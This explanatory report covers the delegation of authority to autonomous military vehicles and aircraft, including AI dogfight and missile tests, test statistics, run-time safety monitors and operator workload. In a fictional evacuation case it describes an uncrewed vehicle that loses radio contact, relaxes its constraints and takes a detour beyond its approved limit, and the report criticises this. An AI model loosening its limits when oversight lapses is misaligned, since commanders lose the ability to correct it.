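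The budget in the formula above limits average exposure across trips, a weaker guarantee than most commanders would expect. A policy that exposes the truck for 40 minutes on one trip in twenty, and not at all on the others, satisfies a two-minute budget. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that an expected budget "does not guarantee safety on individual trajectories" and therefore recommends additional protection while the machine is running, such as a separate program that blocks unsafe actions. That protection depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and on continuous enforcement.

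Budgets also complicate delegation, because a shared budget links two legs of a journey that a staff could otherwise plan separately. If the truck may be in view for 20 minutes in total and uses 15 on the first leg, it has 5 left for the second. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) addresses this problem by searching over ways to divide the budget. Jamgochian and colleagues prove that if every lower-level controller keeps within its share, the whole plan keeps within the overall budget, even if the planner has to stop searching early. Without such controllers, a monitor can interrupt a manoeuvre that is about to break a limit, but the vehicle may by then be somewhere with no safe way out.

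In what researchers call a feudal scheme, a "manager" program chooses a goal and a "worker" program earns reward for reaching it. In one design, described in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the manager can send one of three messages, each of which rewards the worker for getting closer to a different object. Only the top manager receives the real reward for the task, a principle that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls "reward hiding".

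Reward hiding makes workers easier to train and reuse, but a worker rewarded for reaching a bridge will keep trying to reach it after the bridge has stopped mattering. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes the principle by having its worker maximise R + αRᴵ, where R is the real reward, Rᴵ is the reward for following the manager's goal, and α sets how heavily the manager's goal counts. The smaller α is, the more the worker acts on its own estimate of what serves the overall purpose rather than on the manager's goal. The manager can also have a longer time horizon than the worker. Armies must likewise decide how far human subordinates should act on the overall purpose rather than the specific order, and many have settled on telling them the purpose.

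### Commander's intent and mission command

In mission command, a leader states what to achieve and why, sets limits and acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back some 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, although member armies practise it in quite different ways.

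The central tool of mission command is commander's intent, which in Australian doctrine covers an operation's "purpose, method and end state". If a driver taking radio batteries to an outpost finds the road blocked, knowing why the batteries are needed helps the driver judge whether they can arrive later or whether a spare radio from a nearer unit would do. Doctrine calls this disciplined initiative, in which a subordinate solves the problem independently but stays within the commander's intent.

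Hepworth and colleagues propose extending mission command to machines, so that a person commands and the machine handles local execution. They offer this as an alternative to meaningful human control, a widely used idea that they take to mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They argue that constant oversight needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up much of the speed that forces want from autonomy.

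A fictional case illustrates the process. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to take the casualty to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: fast and exposed, partly covered, or slow and well hidden. The commander chooses the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

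On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks its route, and the detour would add another 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it is in a radio dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. Partway through the detour, the message reaches the commander, who approves.

The case is useful because the order is ambiguous. Taken literally, the 5 percent figure requires the vehicle to report. The paper also treats it as the most the vehicle may deviate without approval. An experienced driver would probably know from training which meaning the commander intended, but for a machine, someone has to specify the meaning in advance.

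The vehicle's response to lost contact is also questionable. The paper describes the vehicle as relaxing its constraints and moving to a higher level of autonomy. A limit that loosens when the radio fails gives the least protection when nobody can correct a mistake. The commander could have avoided this by adding a second limit that permitted the same action, for example a detour of up to 10 percent if no reply came within two minutes.

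*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) comes closer to this with an earlier proposal for "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. A commander who knows the system intimately prepares and signs the directive, which sets out what the machine may do in a range of situations. More senior commanders receive a summary and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. The drawback is that a directive covers only situations that somebody foresaw, while commanders rely on intent largely to deal with unforeseen ones.

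Can a machine follow the principles of mission command at all? Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army in 2020, gave a mixed answer, and Hepworth and colleagues revise it upwards:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, if it means confidence in how the machine functions |
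| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust stays at "no" because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. The upgrades to other ratings rest partly on recent advances in AI and partly on the evacuation story, in which the vehicle succeeds because the story's writers chose that outcome. The "yes" for shared understanding looks especially generous, because the same chapter reports that researchers measure only how well people understand machines, usually with questionnaires, and that machines' own understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

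The authors are more cautious about building such a vehicle. They accept that it would need the commander's intent, the constraints and the available actions in a form a machine can process. They suggest an ontology, a formal dictionary of concepts and the relations between them, and point to Onto4MAT, which some of them helped develop. It would represent roles, effects, constraints and justifications, so that people and machines could refer to the same things.

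The 2002 architecture already included a sample command that sends a vehicle to the crest of a hill. It has entries for the position, heading and speed on arrival, the time allowed, the speed limit, and stealth on a scale from 1 to 100. A programmer could quickly add the 5 percent rule, but the sample has no entry for why the vehicle should go to the hill. Current language models can process a sentence about purpose far more easily than the software of 2002 could, but a commander still needs some way to check that the machine has drawn the right conclusions from it. In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats the mission, route and main constraints back before it leaves, as a soldier would. This catches a misheard order, but not a misunderstanding that appears only when something unexpected happens, such as a fallen tree blocking the road.

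### Weapons control status

Armed forces already have a compact way to grade one kind of delegated authority. Air defence crews in the United States and other NATO countries operate under a weapons control status, which a commander can change with a two-word message:

- Weapons hold: the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Weapons tight: the crew may also fire at targets that it has positively identified as hostile.
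- Weapons free: the crew may fire at any target that it has not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified targets. Suppose a program counts an aircraft as identified once its confidence passes 95 percent, and it gives an approaching aircraft a 70 percent chance of being hostile. With the same equipment and evidence, it may fire under weapons free but not under weapons tight. In terms of the decision process, the weapons control status determines which actions are available for a given belief.

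The scheme is an attractive model for machines because it is brief, crews already know it, and it separates permission from capability. A commander can also set different statuses for different types of aircraft. But much of the delegated authority lies in the identification rules. Whoever chose 95 percent in the example influenced the outcome as much as the commander who chose "tight". The status also covers only the decision to fire, not where a crew should move or what the mission is for.

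A commander could set similar limits on how a supply truck chooses its route. "Hold" would mean stopping until someone approves a change of route, "tight" would allow only roads that engineers have surveyed, and "free" would allow any ground that the orders do not forbid.

### Twenty minutes without contact

This example uses invented figures to show how such a decision might come out. An uncrewed truck carrying batteries to an outpost has 30 minutes left to drive on its planned road when the radio link fails for 20 minutes. The scoring deducts 1 point for each minute of delay and 500 points for losing the truck and its load.

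There is a 20 percent chance that the enemy now covers the planned road. If it does, the truck has a 30 percent chance of being destroyed on that route. Otherwise the road is safe. A track through the woods, within the commander's limits, adds 12 minutes and carries a 1 percent risk of loss whatever the enemy has done. If the truck waits, it runs a 0.1 percent risk of loss each minute. When the link returns, the commander will know whether the road is safe.

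If the truck keeps to its old plan, it loses no time but has a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent chance of being destroyed, an expected loss of 0.06 × 500 = 30 points. If it replans within its limits, it loses 12 points for the delay and 0.01 × 500 = 5 for the risk, or 17 in all. If it waits, it loses 20 points for the delay and 0.02 × 500 = 10 for the risk. There is also a one-in-five chance that it must still take the track after waiting, which adds 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 and brings the total to 33.4.

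| Choice | Average delay | Chance of loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the link | 22.4 minutes | 2.2% | 33.4 |
| Replan within the limits | 12 minutes | 1% | 17 |
| Carry on with the old plan | None | 6% | 30 |

Replanning loses the fewest points here, but that result depends on the conditions. The old plan would do better if the chance that the enemy covers the road were below about 11 percent, and waiting would do better if the link were certain to return within nine minutes. In practice, the length of the outage would be unknown, and a truck that waits nine minutes and then takes the track loses 30.5 points, slightly more than if it had stayed on the road.

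The value of the truck matters even more. If the penalty for losing it were 50 points instead of 500, the expected penalty would be 3 for carrying on, 12.5 for replanning and 23.5 for waiting, so the truck should drive straight down the road. No sensor can measure the truck's value. Baker and Phillips list survival among the basic purposes of an autonomous system but add that a higher level may sacrifice a lower one, as a fuse burns out to save a circuit. Whether a truck can be sacrificed depends on how many others the commander has and what is waiting at the outpost.

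The twenty-minute silence is longer than the planning horizon of a vehicle (50 seconds) or a section (10 minutes) in the 2002 architecture. In that time a section would normally make 24 new plans and a platoon 4. A truck with only driving software would run out of guidance in the first minute. Unless its superiors' planning continues on board in some form, the truck has to stop.

### Where the theory fails

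Suppose there is also a shortcut through a village that adds only 2 minutes and carries the same 1 percent risk as the track. Its expected penalty is 7 points, less than half that of the track, so a planner without limits would choose it. The commander has forbidden the village because fighting there could kill its inhabitants, but the points do not account for their deaths, so only the prohibition keeps the truck out. If the commander had thought it too obvious to mention, the planner would have sent the truck through the village, and the route would have scored well.

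People often leave such things out because they assume a subordinate shares their background. Mistakes in a goal can also be subtle. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might conclude that it has grown fond of the sergeant, but the actual cause is a quirk in its reward function that gives too much weight to familiar data. The fault is harmless in this example, but soldiers who explain it as affection might not look for the cause.

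*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) gives a clearer example. A robot must cross from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. The designer splits the job into two tasks, leaving the first room and reaching the goal in the second. Suppose the designer lets the second task end either at the goal or when the robot leaves the room, which seems natural because the first task also ends at a door. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it, starts the first task again, and shuttles between the rooms forever, even though it completes each task every time.

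Local success can harm the wider plan even without such a mistake. An upper and a lower door connect the two rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The first task rewards the robot only for leaving quickly, so it takes the nearer door. If it stands 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one, it leaves by the lower door and needs 8 moves in total, when the upper door would have taken 6. Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each part is the best possible given the parts below it, even if the whole is not. A truck that crosses a river by the nearest bridge, and so ends up on the wrong side of a minefield, has the same problem.

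In the maze, the designer can fix this by giving the lower level a value for each way of finishing its task. If the first task counts the upper door as −2 and the lower door as −6, the robot makes the right choice. Commander's intent does roughly the same for a driver. But the designer has to know those values. Algorithms can find them by solving the whole problem repeatedly, but this may take as long as planning without a hierarchy, so in practice a programmer usually guesses. The values also change with the situation. If an enemy mines the ground beyond the upper door, the lower door becomes the better choice, but a truck out of contact may keep using the old values.

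Giving the lower levels more context can slow planning. Hierarchical planning is fast in large part because a program can solve a task without information about its purpose, which makes the task easy to reuse. Each extra fact about the wider plan makes the task less reusable and the search larger. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical learning, concludes that a division of labour helps when it fits the problem but can otherwise slow learning or produce worse behaviour. It gives the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which works until a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A robot that controlled each movement separately might have found a way to open it. An enemy has good reason to look for situations that the truck's ready-made skills can't handle, and to create them while the truck is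 out of radio contact.

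## Simulations and flight tests of machines that choose their own tactics

Much of the public evidence about machines that choose their own tactics comes from air combat. Air combat is convenient to test because the aim is clear, a fight is short, and a person has already decided to fight. Since 2020, American researchers have moved this kind of software from simulators to crewed jets and then to uncrewed ones. In 2026, the US Air Force's uncrewed jets began firing real missiles, though only at virtual targets.

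### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, held the final of a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, which are fought close enough for pilots to see each other. Eight teams had spent less than a year developing their entries, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five fights.

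Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes the pilot, known only as "Banger", as a recent graduate of the weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. The five fights covered five standard scenarios. The Next Web (2020) recounts one exchange in which Banger turned at nine times the force of gravity and dropped to 13,000 feet, where the program could not aim its gun low enough to shoot. Within seconds the program was behind Banger again, and scored a kill from just under 3,000 feet.

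During a fight, the program made all the decisions about flying and shooting. People had settled everything else, including who the enemy was. The program also had exact data on both aircraft at every moment, which Aviation Today (2020) points out never happens in real combat. The contest therefore left out much of what makes tactical decisions hard, such as having to guess where an enemy went after losing sight of it.

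Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the trials, told C4ISRNET that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". A program can learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator that no real aircraft shares, and this can't be detected from its score. In the longer term, Javorsek hoped AI would handle tactical tasks such as dogfighting while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft and concentrated on strategy.

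### Flights with a safety pilot

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then put learned programs in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified to serve as a flying simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16.

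The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

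This is good evidence that a learned program can fly a fighter aggressively without endangering it, but weaker evidence of tactical skill, because Kohler gives no score for the fights. The score may not have mattered much to the team, since Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, described dogfighting as a problem that let engineers start testing AI in the air. The program chose the flight path, while people chose the opponent and the order of the tests and could take back the controls.

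By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. According to DARPA (2026), engineers did not alter the jet's core software but fitted a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control. F-16s with this kit will serve the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme. Its outgoing manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

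### Long-range combat on the Gripen E

At longer ranges, opponents track each other mainly with sensors, and much of the skill lies in reaching a good position to launch a missile without giving the enemy one. The German company Helsing developed a program called Centaur for this task. Its first three flights on a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, took place over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025. On the third, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the target data came from the Gripen E's own sensors, so Centaur did not have the perfect information that Heron's program had. The weapons were simulated.

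Accounts differ slightly on who decided to fire. Saab (2025) states that Centaur flew the manoeuvres and "cued the pilot to fire", which leaves the decision with the pilot. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says Centaur issued "fire commands", which might suggest that the machine gave the order. Saab's version is probably more exact, since TWZ also describes cues. But a cue still influences the decision, because a pilot who has not flown the approach has only a few seconds to judge the shot and gets most of the information from the system that recommends it.

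### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. The two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants 500 of the jets ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

Machines have taken on more of the work in stages. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes, from the manufacturer's statement, a test in which an operator on the ground sent mission-level commands to a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. In the F-22 flight of October 2026, the pilot gave orders from the cockpit to a single YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks.

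Later that month, on 26 October, several of the aircraft flew in formation and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The software was Shield AI's Hivemind. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that the company did not say how many aircraft took part or which models they were, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the flight was.

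In a live-fire test in July 2026, a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", because only a human operator may decide to release them. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements can both be true if a person decides to fire a missile and the machine handles the steps between that decision and the launch. But the wording doesn't make clear whether the operator must approve each shot at a specific aircraft or only a type of target, as with a radar-homing missile.

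The target in July was digital, meaning that the missile flew towards computer coordinates where there was no aircraft. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December the YFQ-42A's first launch from its internal weapons bay, which also used a digital target. Such tests check the data link, the launch sequence and the aircraft's handling, but not whether the aircraft can find and identify an enemy that is trying to hide. Australia's air force went further in one respect in December 2025, when it used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a real target drone with the same type of missile, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

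| Test | What the machine chose | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | All flying and shooting | The scenario and the rules |
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | The flight path | The test plan and the power to disconnect the AI |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvres, and when to recommend a shot | The decision to fire |
| YFQ-44A with F-22, October 2026 | Manoeuvres that carried out broad orders | The orders |
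| YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A missile launches, 2026 | The steps of the launch, within set limits | The decision to release the missile |

The programme has also lost an aircraft, a YFQ-42A that crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the cause to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May. The fault was in a newly designed autopilot, as the company's president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, and not in the software that chooses tactics. In a layered design, though, every tactical decision depends on the layers below it, so an autopilot fault can make even a very good interception plan useless.

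A harder test is about to start. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two aircraft of each model flew to Florida in early December 2026 for Emerald Flag, where they will join crewed fighters in a larger force. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's experimental unit still has some basic questions, including whether the radio and the button that designates a target work properly. Defense Daily's *AI Maturity for Fighter Missions Looms As Big Challenge for CCA*, from October, also suggests that the airframes are ahead of the tactical software.

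### Several vehicles in the field

Aircraft working in groups face difficulties that a single aircraft does not. Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target jets together off California in December 2025, according to Shield AI (2026). A Navy official told NAVAIR (2026), the service's aviation command, that her team had never before flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator.

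The Army has tried a much more varied group of machines at Fort Bragg, in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0. According to Military Times, it used autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors and robots carrying breaching equipment to help get troops through the same obstacle. Soldiers planned the small drones' routes and operated them, and a turret for shooting down enemy drones needed a person's authorisation. The machines therefore probably had limited freedom to choose tactics.

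Military Times mentions no breakdowns, lost links or missed mines, and it is hard to learn much from such a trial without a list of failures. Some failures are likely in a large group. If each of 50 vehicles works on 98 percent of outings, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work on a given day is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A commander needs to know what the other 49 do when one stops in the only gap in a minefield. Shared faults are worse because a jammed network or a bad software update can stop every vehicle at once. Military Times distinguishes a successful demonstration from a repeatable way for a brigade to fight while an enemy disrupts its communications.

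### How many successes are enough

Statistics can show how little a short run of successes proves. Suppose that a machine has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If that number is below 5 percent, a tester who has seen n clean trials can reject the failure rate p at 95 percent confidence. For a confidence level C, the number of clean trials must be at least

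n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 at that confidence level takes 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one.

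By this standard, Heron's five wins are compatible with a program that beats the same pilot as little as 55 percent of the time. If all 21 flights of the X-62A had included dogfights, and the safety pilots had never intervened, the true rate of necessary interventions could still be as high as 13 percent per flight. Centaur's three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. The real rates may be far lower, and engineers have other evidence, such as ground tests and analysis of the code. But the flights alone cannot establish the reliability an air force would want before sending hundreds of these aircraft into shared airspace.

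A computer can simulate a million fights in the time a squadron needs to fly a few. A million runs without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 3 in a million, but only in the simulator. If the simulator omits a kind of jamming that occurs on one real mission in twenty and always defeats the machine, the real failure rate is at least 5 percent, and more simulated runs would not reveal it.

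A program's failure rate can rise as its enemy learns. If one of 50 possible opening manoeuvres reliably beats the program, it will lose 2 percent of fights against a tester who picks openings at random, but nearly all fights against an enemy who has discovered that opening. Banger had only five fights to find such a weakness, while a real air force could study captured software, radar recordings and earlier losses for months. Testers can pay skilled pilots or train rival programs to search for weaknesses. This finds more faults than random trials, but testers cannot be sure it finds them all.

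### Recertification, retesting and trust by mission

The Air Force's approach treats approval of autonomous systems as temporary. It calls for periodic recertification, new tests after software updates, and estimates of trust specific to the mission at hand. Air forces treat pilots similarly, requiring regular check flights and separate qualifications for different aircraft and tasks.

Frequent software updates make it hard to accumulate clean trials, because strictly each new version starts with none. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over its 21 flights, so the program used in the September 2023 fights was not the one that first flew in December 2022. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) considered it a strength of the aircraft that engineers could fly a program, revise it and fly it again within hours. Shield AI expects the Air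 Force eventually to fly one day, update the software overnight and fly again the next. At one flight a day, 299 clean trials would take about ten months, so a force that updates overnight can never complete them for any version.

Testers therefore have to reuse some evidence from one version to the next. They can rerun a large library of simulated missions after each change, then fly a few live missions to check that the simulator still predicts the aircraft's behaviour. The AFRL official called this comparison critical. Testers can also limit new tests to the parts that changed, as long as the parts do not affect one another in unexpected ways, which is a large assumption with learned software.

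Trust for a particular mission follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose that 299 clean flights in quiet conditions have ruled out a failure rate above 1 percent there, and that nobody has flown the machine under heavy jamming. For a mission with a 30 percent chance of heavy jamming, the most cautious estimate of the failure rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.7%.

A commander might approve the aircraft for a patrol over friendly territory but refuse it for a strike the same day. Pilots' confidence is a different kind of evidence. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* describes it as growing with repetition, but pilots may gain it by repeating the same easy mission.

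Testers also have to check whether the machine obeyed its limits, even when the mission succeeded. Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024) lists this among the concerns of an industry task force, which wants to verify that a system "performed within its delegated and bounded authority", wording that closely matches the Air Force's 2022 definition. Whether testers can verify this depends on how the commander phrases the limit. For example, they can't tell from a flight log whether an aircraft "avoided unnecessary risk" unless someone has defined the phrase in advance.

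### How a run-time safety monitor works

Tests cannot cover every situation, so engineers also add a run-time safety monitor, a separate program that checks each command from the main software before the aircraft carries it out. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft and whether a simple backup manoeuvre could still keep it within its limits from there. If it could, the monitor allows the command; otherwise, it switches to the backup manoeuvre and returns control to the main software once the aircraft is safe.

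The monitor can be small and follow fixed rules because it doesn't have to evaluate whether a tactic is clever or determine why a neural network chose it. This makes it much easier to verify than the network. On the X-62A, what AFRL calls a safety trip system shared the monitoring with safety pilots, whom an uncrewed aircraft would not have on board.

The monitor has to act well before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft must stay above 1,500 metres and is losing height at 200 metres per second. The monitor takes half a second to react, and the backup manoeuvre then slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The aircraft will lose

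200 × 0.5 + 200² / (2 × 40) = 600 metres

before it levels out, so the monitor must take over at 2,100 metres or higher. At half the rate of descent, the loss is only 175 metres and the monitor can wait until 1,675. A single fixed warning height would be too low for the first dive or needlessly high for the second.

The calculation depends on accurate data. If the aircraft is heavier than the monitor's figures suggest, and the backup manoeuvre slows the descent by only 30 metres per second every second, the aircraft loses about 767 metres and descends 167 metres below its limit. Weight errors do happen, as the YFQ-42A crash shows. Engineers can add a margin for them, but a monitor with wide margins will repeatedly interrupt legitimate manoeuvres. Such a monitor would probably have stopped the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes. Limits can also conflict, for example when the only way to avoid another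 aircraft is to cross a border, and a person has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

A monitor can enforce some limits on weapons in the same way. It can block a launch outside a permitted area or without a valid, recent authorisation from an operator, and it can keep doing so when the radio link fails. But it cannot check whether the sensors have identified the target correctly. If they mistake an airliner for a bomber, and an operator who sees the same data approves the shot, the monitor will allow the launch.

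## Experiments with people who supervise autonomous units

A safety monitor cannot detect a misidentified target, so a person has to, and that person may be watching several other machines. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in simulators. The results are fairly encouraging for small numbers of machines and much less clear for large ones.

A supervisor needs situation awareness. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines this, in the standard way, as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. With a group of supply trucks, this means knowing where the third truck is, why it has stopped and whether it will still arrive before dark. One common test is to freeze a simulation partway through and ask the operator to recall such facts. Fang and colleagues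 identified 2,860 empirical studies of situation awareness, and observe that autonomy changes the person's role from controller to supervisor or collaborator. This makes awareness harder to maintain, because a supervisor has to remember to check where a truck is, which a driver learns by steering it.

### The Army's two-week simulation

In a study dated 30 September 2026, the US Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers run a mixed air and ground formation against a human-controlled enemy force in a two-week simulation. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, one of the Army's planned new rotorcraft, and a shared supply of "launched effects", small drones that a larger vehicle or aircraft releases. Military Times reports that the formation adapted quickly, developed effective ways of coordinating, and kept "subjective workload" stable as the missions became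 more complex.

The human opponents are a strength of the design because they can look for weaknesses, which a scripted enemy cannot do. The workload finding is harder to interpret. The soldiers rated their own workload, and they gained practice over the two weeks. If the harder missions came later, growing skill could have hidden the extra difficulty, and a new crew sent straight into the hardest mission might be overwhelmed. People who fall behind also tend to drop tasks to keep their effort bearable, so a soldier who had stopped checking one of the robots might well report a comfortable workload.

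Biometric devices can supplement self-reports. In an exercise that simulated attacks on Guam, a team leader wore one so researchers could follow her workload as events happened. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, her most stressful moment came when several missiles were inbound and she had to explain the tactical picture to a senior decision-maker who wanted her recommendations. She also mentioned nearby chatter unrelated to the mission. Neither source of stress had much to do with the number of machines, so a study that varies only that number could miss much of what burdens a supervisor.

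Thirteen soldiers is also a small sample, and if they worked as a single formation, the study has only one data point on how formations perform. If one operator in ten had serious trouble with a particular display, there would still be about a 25 percent chance that none of the 13 did. Military Times reports no effect sizes and no comparison with a conventional formation. The study therefore supports the claim that soldiers can run such a formation in a simulator, but not the claim that they fight better with it than with a conventional one.

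A companion study by the same laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance and screening (watching an area to give early warning), lists trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental workload as needing more research. The two studies are compatible if workload depends heavily on the task and the quality of the radio link, but this is hard to settle because most experiments are small. AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems* reports an Army researcher's observation that most studies use two to four people and one machine, while a platoon has 20 or 30 soldiers and may have several systems.

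### How many units one person can supervise

A brigade cannot use large numbers of autonomous vehicles if each one needs a soldier's continuous attention. The retired soldiers Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, whose analysis Military Times summarises, expect operators to progress from running single systems to supervising several and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations. How far they get depends partly on two quantities:

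- Neglect time (NT) is how long a unit can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
- Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level, including the time spent working out what has happened.

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, including Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, used these quantities to estimate "fan-out", the number of similar units that one person can run:

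FO = NT / IT + 1.

The 1 counts the unit the operator is currently helping. If a supply truck can drive for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes, the operator can help five other trucks before the first needs help again. The fan-out is therefore 10 / 2 + 1 = 6.

This works only if the trucks take turns. In practice, two of them may reach blocked roads in the same minute, and the second has to wait. A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. It assumes that each truck calls for help at random, after 10 minutes of driving on average, and that each call takes an average of 2 minutes. (The model also lets the length of the calls vary at random.) With N trucks, the share of time in which the operator has nothing to do is

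P₀ = 1 / Σₙ [N! / (N − n)!] (IT / NT)ⁿ,

where n runs from 0 to N. The average time that a truck waits before the operator turns to it is

W = N × IT / (1 − P₀) − NT − IT.

| Trucks | Average wait for attention | Trucks driving, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 1.6 |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 2.4 |
| 4 | 78 seconds | 3.0 |
| 5 | 119 seconds | 3.6 |
| 6 | 171 seconds | 4.0 |

If the trucks took perfect turns asking for help, five of the six would be driving at any moment. Because calls come at random, only four are on average, and the sixth truck adds less than half a truck to that average. A commander who wants an average wait of no more than a minute should assign this operator three trucks, half the number the formula gives. If one event, such as jamming, stops all six trucks at once, the last waits 10 minutes for help.

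Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell examined operator delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation in which people managed several uncrewed aircraft. They counted both the time an aircraft waits in a queue and the time it waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. Including these waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 percent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. More autonomy shortens the queue but gives the operator fewer reasons to look at each aircraft. Even when the aircraft acted on their own unless the operator objected, the predicted number fell by 36 percent.

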